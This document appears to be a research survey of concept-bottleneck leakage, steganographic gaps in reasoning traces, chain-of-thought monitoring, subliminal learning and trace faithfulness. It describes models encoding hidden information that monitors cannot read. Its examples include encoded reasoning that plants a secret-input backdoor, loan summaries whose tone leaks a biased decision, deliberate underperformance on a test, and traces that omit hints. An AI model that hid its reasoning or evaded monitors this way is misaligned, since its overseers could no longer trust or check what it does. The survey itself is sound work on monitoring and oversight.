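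As a benchmark, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's estimates with the true concept values, then compared its accuracy with that of a new reader trained on true values. The difference shows how much the original reader relied on something other than the concept values. On a collection of rendered 3D shapes, two models both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. In this test, one matched the new reader's accuracy, but the other, trained with a smaller λ, scored 67 percentage points lower than the new reader. CTL and ICL both distinguished the two models. The older Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which trains small networks to predict each concept from the estimates of the others, gave scores too variable to distinguish them.

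They then trained many models in eight settings. Six used three artificial datasets, each with two levels of dependence between concepts, and the other two used the bird photographs and images of skin lesions. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the loss of accuracy in the benchmark.

| Score | Range of correlations | Settings with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 of 8 |
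| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 of 8 |
| OIS | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 of 8 |

CTL had a higher correlation than OIS in all eight settings, but ICL had a slightly lower one in three. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless write that both of their scores consistently outperform OIS. The benchmark is also imperfect because, as they note, a model may respond well to corrections and still leak. A moderate correlation can therefore reflect weaknesses in the benchmark as well as in the score.

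Both new scores were close to zero for hard models, but OIS was not. Parisini and colleagues count this as a success because they believe hard models cannot leak, a view that Sun and colleagues dispute.

### Text without labels

These measures all compare what the model passes on with the concept's known value. The surface meaning of a reasoning trace has no such known value. We could ask another model to summarise each trace and treat the summary as the surface meaning, but then every detail the summary omitted would count as hidden.

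Mutual information also does not account for the computation needed to extract an answer. A prompt about 17 boxes of 24 pens already determines that there are 408 pens. A reader with unlimited computing power could work this out from the prompt alone, so a trace containing the intermediate products 340 and 68 adds zero bits about the correct answer, however much it helps a model that cannot do the multiplication in one pass. Conversely, an encrypted text can contain as much information about an answer as the original, although nobody without the key can use it.

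Steganography researchers traditionally compare a suspicious message with a known distribution of innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for reasoning traces, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which traces hide something. Normal reasoning also varies considerably between models. Asking a model whether a trace looks suspicious is unreliable too, because odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training and a trace with hidden content can look ordinary.

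They start instead from usable information, which depends on who is reading. Let V be a class of readers, such as a particular model under various prompts, and let u be a measure of success, such as accuracy. U(Y | X) is the best average success that any reader in V achieves from the context X alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best they achieve when they also have the text Z. The usable information in Z is the improvement:

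I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

By this measure, the trace about the pens is informative to a model that needs its intermediate results. A trace in French contains no usable information for readers who know only English. Translating it into English would create usable information for them, even though processing a text can never add mutual information.

The measure can also differ from mutual information in the coin example. Suppose the concept is true half the time, and the only permitted readers answer "heads" whenever the score exceeds a fixed cutoff. The best cutoffs, such as 0.75, give the right answer for three of the four scores. Such a reader gains 25 percentage points over guessing, although the score fully determines how the coin landed.

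### The difference between two readers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues define the steganographic gap by comparing two readers. The receiver knows any private code in the text. The sentinel is equally capable but does not know the code. The gap is the receiver's gain from the text minus the sentinel's gain.

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel are each right 50% of the time without the text. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 30/40 = 0.75, which means that three quarters of the receiver's gain from the text is unavailable to the sentinel.

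The sentinel thus replaces the missing label, because its gain estimates how much a competent reader without a private code learns from the text. To test whether a model's own traces contain such a code, the experimenters use the model that wrote them as the receiver. They give each model the question, with or without the trace, and ask for an immediate answer with no further reasoning. This test measures the effect of the text as a whole, so nobody has to find or decode the hidden part.

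Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues first tested the measure on artificial differences between readers. One model wrote traces for mathematics and reasoning problems and then read them unchanged. The sentinel, another copy of the same model, received versions in which a growing proportion of the words were unreadable. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0, when all the words were legible, to 1, when none were.

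A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train models to follow a series of coin flips. One model reasoned in ordinary words, and two others used private codewords for heads and tails, one with a small codebook and the other with a larger one. When the same model was both receiver and sentinel, the normalised gap was close to zero. The gap was 0.92 when the receiver was the model with the larger codebook and the sentinel was the model without codewords.

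The size of the gap did not depend only on the number of unfamiliar codewords. Two sentinels each lacked two codewords, but the gap was 0.29 when the small-codebook model read the larger codebook and 0.70 when the ordinary model read the small one. Learning one codebook apparently helped the first sentinel with another. Counting the codewords a sentinel has learned therefore does not predict its ability, which has to be measured.

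Giving the sentinel more time to reason about the codewords also reduced the gap. With more time, it stated the correct meanings more often, so at least part of the improvement came from decoding the text. The gap therefore depends on the sentinel's effort as well as on the text.

The gap also depends on what the readers are trying to find out. In another test, the encoding changed the words in mathematical traces but left the numbers readable. When the task was to predict the answer, the gap stayed near zero because the sentinel could use the numbers. When the task was to detect whether a trace mentioned being evaluated, the gap rose sharply as the experimenters encoded more of the words. A small gap on the original task therefore does not establish that a monitor can read the parts of the trace it needs for another task.

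The gap can also miss information that the original model is able to read, as an experiment on loan applications shows. A model penalized for mentioning nationality learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed the expected decision, which depended on the applicant's nationality in this biased dataset. Given only the summary and the application without the nationality, both this model and the original predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time. The summary improved the original model's predictions more, so the gap was negative.

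Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues conclude that the encoding was public, because any capable model could read it. This fits the definition of surface meaning if we assume that a competent reader notices tone. But neither model could recover the applicant's nationality from the summary. The summary revealed what the decision would be but not its basis, which a monitor checking for discrimination would need to know.

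### Finding an equally able sentinel

A difference between two readers can have causes other than a private code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin recorded as 0 or 1 and a signal that adds random noise to that number. The signal hides nothing. A receiver that chooses a sensible cutoff is right about 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points. They regard this gap as evidence that the sentinel is unsuitable, but in practice the gap alone is not enough to tell whether the sentinel or the text is responsible.

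A weak sentinel can also make the gap too small. It extracts less from difficult text than a strong one does, but it benefits more from easy text. In the experiment with unreadable words, with a 3-billion-parameter sentinel instead of the 14-billion-parameter one, the gap was negative while most of the text was still legible. The smaller model was worse at solving the problems alone, so it had more to gain from reading another model's reasoning.

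Even a more advanced sentinel may be a poor match. In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write encoded reasoning while planting a program flaw that only a particular secret input would trigger. They then tested whether various models could recover that input from the trace. The table gives the normalised gap by number of training examples.

| Sentinel | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
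|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The GPT-4.1 models recovered much of the information, perhaps because they were closely related to the writer. GPT-5 recovered none in the last column, but the GPT-5 models often returned empty replies when given encoded text. The measure treats an empty reply as a failure to understand, so the gap of 1.00 does not show that GPT-5 could not decode the text. The paper says that the gap grew with training for all the sentinels, but the results for GPT-5-mini do not support this.

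The loan experiment used an earlier version of the same model as the sentinel. But training that teaches a model a private code may also make it better at the task or at following written reasoning, and any of these changes could increase the trained model's gain from a trace. Testing both versions on traces known to be readable would help tell these causes apart, although such traces may not require the same skills.

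The definition also requires the best performance each reader can achieve, whereas experiments measure the performance that particular prompts elicit. The measured gap will be too large if the prompts elicit too little from the sentinel, and too small if they elicit too little from the receiver. A receiver that recognised the test could also shrink the gap by deliberately performing badly.

A text can contain hidden information even when the gap is zero and the readers are perfectly matched. For example, a watermark that identifies a text's origin does not help with the question the readers are answering. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message could leave the gap at zero on all of them but produce a positive gap on another question. They also prove that a message may be useful only when combined with a fact that the test omits, such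 as whether the model is in real use. Broader testing still helps, because adding questions can only shrink the set of messages that would escape notice.

### What a monitor can learn from a trace

A monitor usually has a narrower aim than finding all the information in a trace, because it judges one attribute of the output, such as whether a program is rigged to pass its tests. With X, Z and O again for the prompt, trace and output, and Y now for this attribute, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues divide the information that trace and output share into two parts:

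I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part concerns the attribute, and the second concerns everything else about the output. Suppose that, for a certain prompt, half of a model's programs are rigged and half use a loop, independently of whether they are rigged. If the trace reveals only whether the program will use a loop, the trace and output share 1 bit of information, but all of it is in the second part, so a monitor would learn nothing about whether the program is rigged.

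Neither part can be negative, so if the trace and output share no information, the trace contains none about the attribute. Shared information is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a trace to help a monitor. It also does not show that the trace guided the model's reasoning, since a trace that only explains or repeats an answer also shares information with it.

The result concerns ideal monitors, which know exactly how likely the model is to produce each output. Let δ be the accuracy of an ideal monitor with the prompt and trace, minus the accuracy of one with the prompt alone. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show that

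0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The bound uses only the information the trace carries about the attribute, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), rather than all the information the trace shares with the output. If a trace contains 0.02 nats about the attribute, the gain in accuracy is at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The gain for a yes-or-no attribute can never exceed 50 points, so the bound adds no constraint above 0.125 nats. It can therefore show that a nearly uninformative trace is of little help, but not that an informative one will be useful.

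The comparison with an ideal prompt-only monitor also makes some traces look less useful than they are in practice. If a model always rigs its program for a certain prompt, the ideal monitor already knows this, so δ is zero. A real monitor does not know this but might learn it from the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for information being easier to extract from a trace than from elsewhere.

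Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. Let q be the monitor's expectation of the output after reading the prompt and trace, and let v be its judgement of the attribute for a given output. The corresponding true distributions are π and g. The distance between the monitor's predictions and the ideal ones is then at most

E[KL(π ‖ q)] + E[KL(g ‖ v)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and E denotes an average. If the whole distance is ε, the monitor's accuracy differs from the ideal by at most √(2ε).

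The first term, the information gap, is large if the monitor misreads the trace and expects an honest program when the model is about to write a rigged one. A private code widens this gap. The second term, the elicitation error, is large if the monitor would fail to recognise a rigged program even when shown the program itself. An ambiguous definition of "rigged" adds to this error, and a monitor that was better at reading private codes would not remove it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, whose ability to reason in private codes they consider limited.

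If the model monitors itself, the information gap is zero by construction, because the model predicts its output with the same probabilities that generate it. This fits an earlier finding that a model trained to write encoded reasoning was its own best monitor. However, self-monitoring doesn't remove the elicitation error, and it works only if the model reports the information it has extracted from the reasoning.

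Estimates of shared information also depend on the reader. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues sample 16 traces for a prompt. They divide the probability the model assigns to an output after its own trace by the average probability it assigns to that output after all 16. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is four, which corresponds to 2 bits. Because the model itself computes the probabilities, the estimate fully counts information written in a private code. In one of their training runs, the estimate was highest for text that the monitor could not read.

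## Does writing the bottleneck in words close the leak?

A bottleneck made of ordinary text can still leak, even though a person can read it and it contains no decimal scores. Text can carry far more information than a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a reader can learn regularities in wording just as the bird classifier's reader learned to tell a mallard from a goose by the difference between scores of 0.96 and 0.91.

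### How much a text can carry

A hundred yes-or-no concepts allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so they can carry at most 100 bits. Text can carry much more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a trace of 1,000 tokens can carry up to about 16,600 bits.

Real text holds far less, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish and the rest are not equally likely. A token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A competent model might give "340" a probability of 0.99 after "17 × 20 is", so that token would add only 0.014 bits. At an average of one bit per token, a 1,000-token trace would hold 1,000 bits.

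Many of those bits go into what the trace says. With X for the prompt, Z for the trace and M for its surface meaning, and assuming that the text determines its meaning, the entropy has two parts:

H(Z | X) = H(M | X) + H(Z | M, X)

The first part is the uncertainty about what the model will say, and the second is the freedom of wording that remains once the meaning is fixed. An encoded side channel can use only the second part, but even a little freedom may be enough to carry an answer. Twenty places where two wordings suit equally well provide 20 bits, enough to single out one of about a million messages. Identifying one bird species among 200 takes 7.6 bits, and the answer to a four-option question takes 2. Limiting a trace's length is therefore unlikely to keep an answer out unless the trace becomes too short to reason in.

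Freedom of wording makes a leak possible, but a leak also requires that the wording vary with the answer and that the reader use this variation. If a writer picks between "so" and "therefore" at random, the choice adds one bit to the text but gives the reader no information about the answer.

Text has one clear advantage over a fixed list of concepts because it can name whatever the list leaves out, which removes much of the pressure to leak that an incomplete list creates. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a concept for whether a bird has a gray breast. A person would record 0 for a bird without one, but a soft model might produce 0.2 because the bird has a gray head or a blue breast, and that number gives the reader an extra hint. A caption can say that the head is gray, which puts the hint in the surface meaning,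 where a person can check it.

### Classifiers that read captions

Ludan and colleagues proposed an early design of this kind, the Text Bottleneck Model, in 2023. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), a language model looks for concepts such as "service" or "food quality" in a set of texts, and the next round adds concepts from the examples that the classifier gets most wrong. GPT-4 labels each text for each concept, and a linear predictor turns the labels into an answer. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this takes several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited the tests to about 250 texts. The design is still a concept bottleneck because the predictor receives only the labels, not the text.

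*Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces the list with a written explanation of an image. During training, a penalty keeps the explanations close to those of a frozen pretrained text generator. But the classifier receives the image's features as well as the explanation, so it can bypass the explanation, much as a reasoning model can bypass its written reasoning by attending to its prompt.

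*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) removes that bypass. A frozen vision-language model writes several captions, usually five, for each image. A simple program then replaces class names and broader category names with neutral phrases such as "the object". A separate text classifier learns to predict the class from the captions alone, and at test time its scores are averaged over each image's captions. The table compares its accuracy with that of HybridCBM, a recent concept bottleneck model that computes its scores from image features.

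| Image collection | Captions only | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 96.42% | 97.93% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 81.14% | 86.22% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 76.92% | 84.25% |
| Food-101 | 93.68% | 92.62% |
| Flowers-102 | 84.23% | 99.23% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 73.90% | 83.67% |

The systems use different image models, so the table does not isolate the effect of text. It does show that captions preserve enough information for most of these distinctions, with the largest loss on flowers.

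Cagliyan and colleagues describe the architecture as leakage-free by construction. They reason that, as in independent training with hard concepts, the classifier cannot influence the captioner and receives no pixels or probabilities. But the classifier is trained on the captioner's output, which makes this sequential training. Mahinpei and colleagues' digit model leaked under sequential training even though the part that predicts concepts had not been trained on the task.

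As with hard concepts, the classifier could learn to recognise a species by a mistake that the captioner regularly makes about it. The captioner may also recognise a mallard, avoid the name as instructed, and describe what mallards usually look like, including parts that the photograph doesn't show. Censoring the name doesn't prevent this. Several captions of one image can also restore some of the information that hard words discard. A single caption either mentions an orange bill or doesn't, but the proportion of the five that mention it gives a rough estimate of the captioner's probability of mentioning it, which is a soft score.

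These are possibilities. Cagliyan and colleagues did not measure how much leakage the captions contain, but they did test whether editing a caption changes the prediction. For the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three collections, they added to each caption the phrase most important for the correct class. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds and by 12 to 13 points on flowers and CIFAR-100. This shows that the classifier depends on the text, but it is weak evidence about leakage. The researchers had ranked the phrases by how much deleting them lowered the score for the correct class, so a phrase that worked through an accidental association would also have passed the test.

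The phrases themselves provide better evidence. GPT-3.5 judged 92% of the phrases found for the bird classes to be associated with their class, compared with 86% for an earlier method that starts from concepts a language model proposed. The classifier's strongest cues therefore mostly make sense to an outside reader. A search for important phrases would still miss information spread across many small wording choices. To detect that, someone would have to reword the captions without looking at the images and see whether accuracy fell.

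### Answering from the trace alone

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) applies the same separation to reasoning. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace. The model reads the question and writes a trace, the software removes the question, and the model has to predict the answer from the trace alone.

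Let z be the trace from the model in training and z′ a trace that a frozen copy of the original model writes for the same question. The reward compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer a:

R = ln π(a | z) − ln π′(a | z′)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 after the new trace and 0.1 after the old one, the reward is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. Training makes traces with high rewards more likely and directly adjusts the network to give the correct answer a higher probability after them. It also penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's traces from the frozen model's, with a weight of 0.1.

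In concept-bottleneck terms, this is joint training, and the penalty plays the role of λ. There are no concept labels, so only the original model's writing habits keep the words from changing meaning.

Viteri and colleagues allowed traces of 50 to 150 tokens. They compared the results with those from the same training with the question kept visible.

| Task | Before training | Trace only | Trace and question |
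|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

The restriction lowers scores only slightly, except on MMLU and GSM8K. The gains over the untrained model call for more caution. On MMLU's four-option questions, that model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so training probably also taught it to answer in the expected form.

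The addition task shows most clearly what the text contributes. Before training, the model listed the numbers and stated a wrong total. After training, it wrote running sums that anyone can check, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133. Replacing a fifth of the characters in these traces eliminated about half of the correct answers, even for the model that could still see the question. On this task, the model evidently relied on the written steps whether or not it could see the question.

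On other tasks, deleting or altering parts of the trace hurt the trace-only model more than the unrestricted model. The trace-only model lost 25 more percentage points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge, 11 more on SVAMP and about 5 more on GSM8K. Much of this difference follows from the design, since a model that can't see the question has only the trace to answer from. Random damage also destroys both the trace's surface meaning and any private code in it, so the test cannot show which of them the model relied on.

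Markovian training removes the direct path from question to answer when the model answers, but the model can still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer. They also accept that the writer and reader could in principle develop a private code, but expect the penalty and the tendencies of gradient descent to discourage it.

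The penalty discourages a code but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the original model would choose evenly between two wordings, and the trained writer always uses the choice to signal which of two answers is right. The divergence rises by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which the weight of 0.1 reduces to a penalty of 0.07. The log-probability of the correct answer rises by 0.69. This comparison is rough because the algorithm rescales rewards within each batch, but a penalty of this size would not by itself outweigh the benefit of the code. A better reason to expect no code is that nothing in this training discourages the writer from stating the answer openly, which is the objection a commenter raised to the 2022 forum post.

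Viteri and colleagues looked for a hidden code by giving traces from a trained Llama model to other models. As training on GSM8K progressed, the traces became more helpful to Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a small and much older model that should be unable to decode anything sophisticated. They conclude that the traces express reasoning in natural language. The result shows that the traces contain information all of these models can use. But the test compares trends and does not measure the steganographic gap, so the traces could still contain extra information that only Llama can use. GPT-2 may also have needed only to copy an answer stated in the trace.

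### What another model takes from a trace

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, examined when a trace starts to help another model. Three stronger reasoning models wrote traces and four weaker ones received them. The researchers cut each trace into ten parts and showed the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. Under one condition the receiver had to answer immediately, and under the other it could continue the reasoning first.

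Receivers given complete traces were almost as accurate as the writers. They came within 0.17 percentage points of the writers' accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and within 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The difference was 3.63 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Without help, one of the receivers solved 16% of the AIME problems, while the writers solved between 70% and 84%.

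The partial traces show how much of this was copying. When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the step where the answer first appeared in the trace. This figure covers only cases where the writer was right and the receiver was right at least once. Cheng and colleagues searched for the correct number anywhere in the trace, so some matches may have been intermediate results that happened to equal the answer.

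They call the appearance of the answer "answer leakage", but it isn't concept leakage or an encoded side channel, because anyone who reads the sentence learns the answer. It still limits what we can learn from a transfer test, since a trace that ends with the correct number will help almost any reader, whatever the quality of the reasoning above it. Cagliyan and colleagues address the same problem by censoring class names in their captions.

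The other benchmarks gave different patterns. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the receivers' first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer, probably because of what the receivers already knew. On ZebraLogic, where each answer is a table with many entries, the trace had stated an average of 82.8% of the entries when receivers first got the whole table right.

Receivers that could keep reasoning did not depend on a stated answer in the same way. On AIME, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. On ZebraLogic, the traces had stated only 37.7% of the entries when the receivers first answered correctly. Some of these successes would have happened without the trace, since the receivers could solve between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems alone. But accuracy generally rose as the receivers saw more of the trace, and several receivers came from different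 model families than the writer. This is good evidence that other models can use much of the useful content in ordinary traces, but it doesn't show whether the same traces also contain something that only the writer can use.

### Traits that pass through filtered numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced in 2025, show that text can transmit something no reader would find in it. In the standard experiment, researchers tell one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls. The teacher then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format. Another copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "owl".

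Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models but much less consistently in open models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect's size also depends heavily on the training method. Students were trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. When all the student's weights could change freely, it named the cat 3% of the time. Another student was trained with a low-rank adapter, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions, called its rank. With rank 1, the student named the cat 87% of the time. Each figure is from the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so other training runs may show a weaker effect.

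Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a by-product of such adapters, usually called LoRA. In their experiments it peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to learning rates that did not suit every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. They could strengthen transfer in high-rank students by penalising large changes in the weights. Full training also transferred the preference when there was far more data. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong a word, although the adapter clearly affects how much of the preference is transferred.

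Nief and colleagues found a second limit that is harder to dismiss. Their students showed the preference mostly when the test began with the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as the training. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the matching prompt and 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument uses squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the output for some input responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The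 dot product of JᵀJΔ with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along Δ, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student had started from different weights, its J would differ and the dot product could be negative.

The argument predicts which way the student will change but not by how much, so it doesn't predict how strong a preference will become. It also applies to a teacher with altered weights, whereas the owl teacher was only given an instruction. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in the network's internal activity that imitates the instruction. Directions taken from one model fitted that model's own replies more reliably than another model's, which would explain why transfer is weaker between models.

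Shared starting weights help but are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of small Pythia models that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median rise among the affected students only.

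| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

When both were different, 5,010 students passed the threshold, while chance would normally produce fewer than 600. The effect is real but usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when all the weights could change, which is further evidence that the effect doesn't come from adapters alone.

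To test what the numbers contain, they then counted how often the biased teacher began a sequence with each number. They built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, independently of the prompt and the numbers before it. The new sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo, another family. In Pythia, then, much of the signal was the teacher's preference for some numbers over others, which is a pattern across many sequences and not a message that could be decoded from any one of them.

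Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of the text it generated. This transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. The two methods differ much as soft and hard concepts do. The text didn't mention animals, but a teacher with a preference for bears still gave bear-related words more probability than usual, and the student could learn from those values. Excluding animal names from the probabilities used in training greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

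Later work extends the effect beyond lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a teacher model can pass on preferences through its numerical answers to an unrelated visual task. The strength of the effect varies with the animal, the model and how the answers are generated. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes reasoning traces for GSM8K problems among its training texts, and finds that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, such as a preference for related animals.

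*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between unrelated models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary questions. The training data in these experiments is prose, from which filters have removed every reference to the teacher's preference that they could detect. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that people and language models can still often identify the preference by reading the prose. Some of what passes between model families may therefore be surface meaning that the filters missed, so claims about this transfer need a separate check from claims about transfer through numbers, which depends much more on a shared base model.

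In subliminal learning, as in the digit experiment, the writer has no incentive to leak. No one rewards the teacher for transmitting its preference, and the student is rewarded only for matching the numbers. The regularity in the numbers is a by-product of how the teacher works, and the student learns it because it helps predict them. A written bottleneck can evidently leak without any training pressure on the writer.

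However, the student receives one fixed fact about the teacher, stored in the student's weights after thousands of examples. A concept bottleneck leaks something new about each input when the reader uses it. Identifying one animal among a thousand takes about 10 bits, spread here over 25,800 sequences. A trace with the answer to its own question hidden in it would have to contain all the necessary bits in a single text.

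## Do today's reasoning models compute through their written reasoning or around it?

A reasoning trace can hide part of a model's computation only if the model uses the trace to reach its answer. If the model bypasses the trace, a private code in it has no effect on the answer, so rewording the trace and checking whether the answer changes can't show whether it contains one.

### Four tests of a trace

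Nobody can yet follow a large model's whole computation, so researchers change one thing and observe what happens to the answer. The table shows four such changes for a problem about 17 boxes of 24 pens. The trace gives the intermediate results 340 and 68, and the answer is 408.

| Change | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint: add to the prompt that a friend thinks the answer is 418 | The hint affected the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention it is incomplete | The hint had no visible effect, so the trace had nothing to mention |
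| Truncate the trace: stop after 340 and demand an answer | The model needed the rest of the text, or at least the extra tokens | The model could already answer at that point |
| Insert an error: change 340 to 350 | The model used the written number | The model ignored the number, or noticed the mistake |
| Reword the trace | The answer depended on the wording, or the rewording lost some of the meaning | The wording didn't matter, or the text didn't |

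A hint can affect the answer in two ways. The model may write correct steps and then answer 418 because the prompt suggested it, which bypasses the written reasoning. Or the hint may distort the steps, for instance by leading the model to write that 17 × 4 is 78, and the answer then follows from the text. Here the model does compute through its written reasoning, but the text omits the reason for the mistake. Removing the hint from the prompt while keeping the trace would help tell these cases apart. If the model still answers 418, the hint affected the answer through the text.

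Truncation has a different weakness. It shows how early a model can give its answer, but a model that could have answered immediately may still use the written steps when it has them.

### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples whose correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the chosen option.

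Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025 by placing a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in only about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. These figures measure how often a trace omits an influence, not whether the influence went through the written reasoning or around it. Barez and colleagues describe one case in which the route is clearer. A model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity found that the answer came from the hint and that the written steps had little effect on it, so the hint's influence bypassed the written reasoning.

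Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, truncated traces and inserted errors into them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites their work as evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a larger model can answer more questions confidently without writing anything, so changes to the text affect it less. This explanation involves no concealment. In their data, the share of answers that changed when the model wrote no trace predicted the results of the other tests well.

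Models also correct mistakes without acknowledging them. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a trace gives the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and a later line uses 13 without mentioning the change.

Results from 2026 help show when models bypass their written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports a finding by Boppana and colleagues that a trace can be "performative", with the model writing long after it has settled on an answer. The early part of such a trace may guide the answer and the rest may have no effect on it. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted this as well as a language-model monitor that read the full trace,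 and probes applied after the trace did better.

So the internal activity already contained as much usable information about the hint as the monitor could get from the text. The model may not have had its answer that early, though, since it may be disposed to follow a hint and still need the text to work out what to do with it. The probes may also have had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples, which a monitor reading the text doesn't necessarily have.

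The results of hint tests depend on the hint as well as the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a preference cue is delivered. A single percentage, such as Claude's 25%, should therefore not be taken as a fixed property of a model's traces.

### Is an incomplete trace a false one?

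Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be sound reasoning, the conclusion must causally depend on those steps, and the steps must include all the relevant causes. The triangle trace fails the first condition, the trigonometry trace fails the second, and the traces that omit hints fail the third. Barez and colleagues conclude from such cases that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that anyone who relies on one should verify it by other means, such as experiments on the model's internal activity. They still favour traces as a means of communication.

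They direct the argument partly at other researchers. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning treat it as a way to interpret models. The count was 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems and 16 of 42 for papers on medicine.

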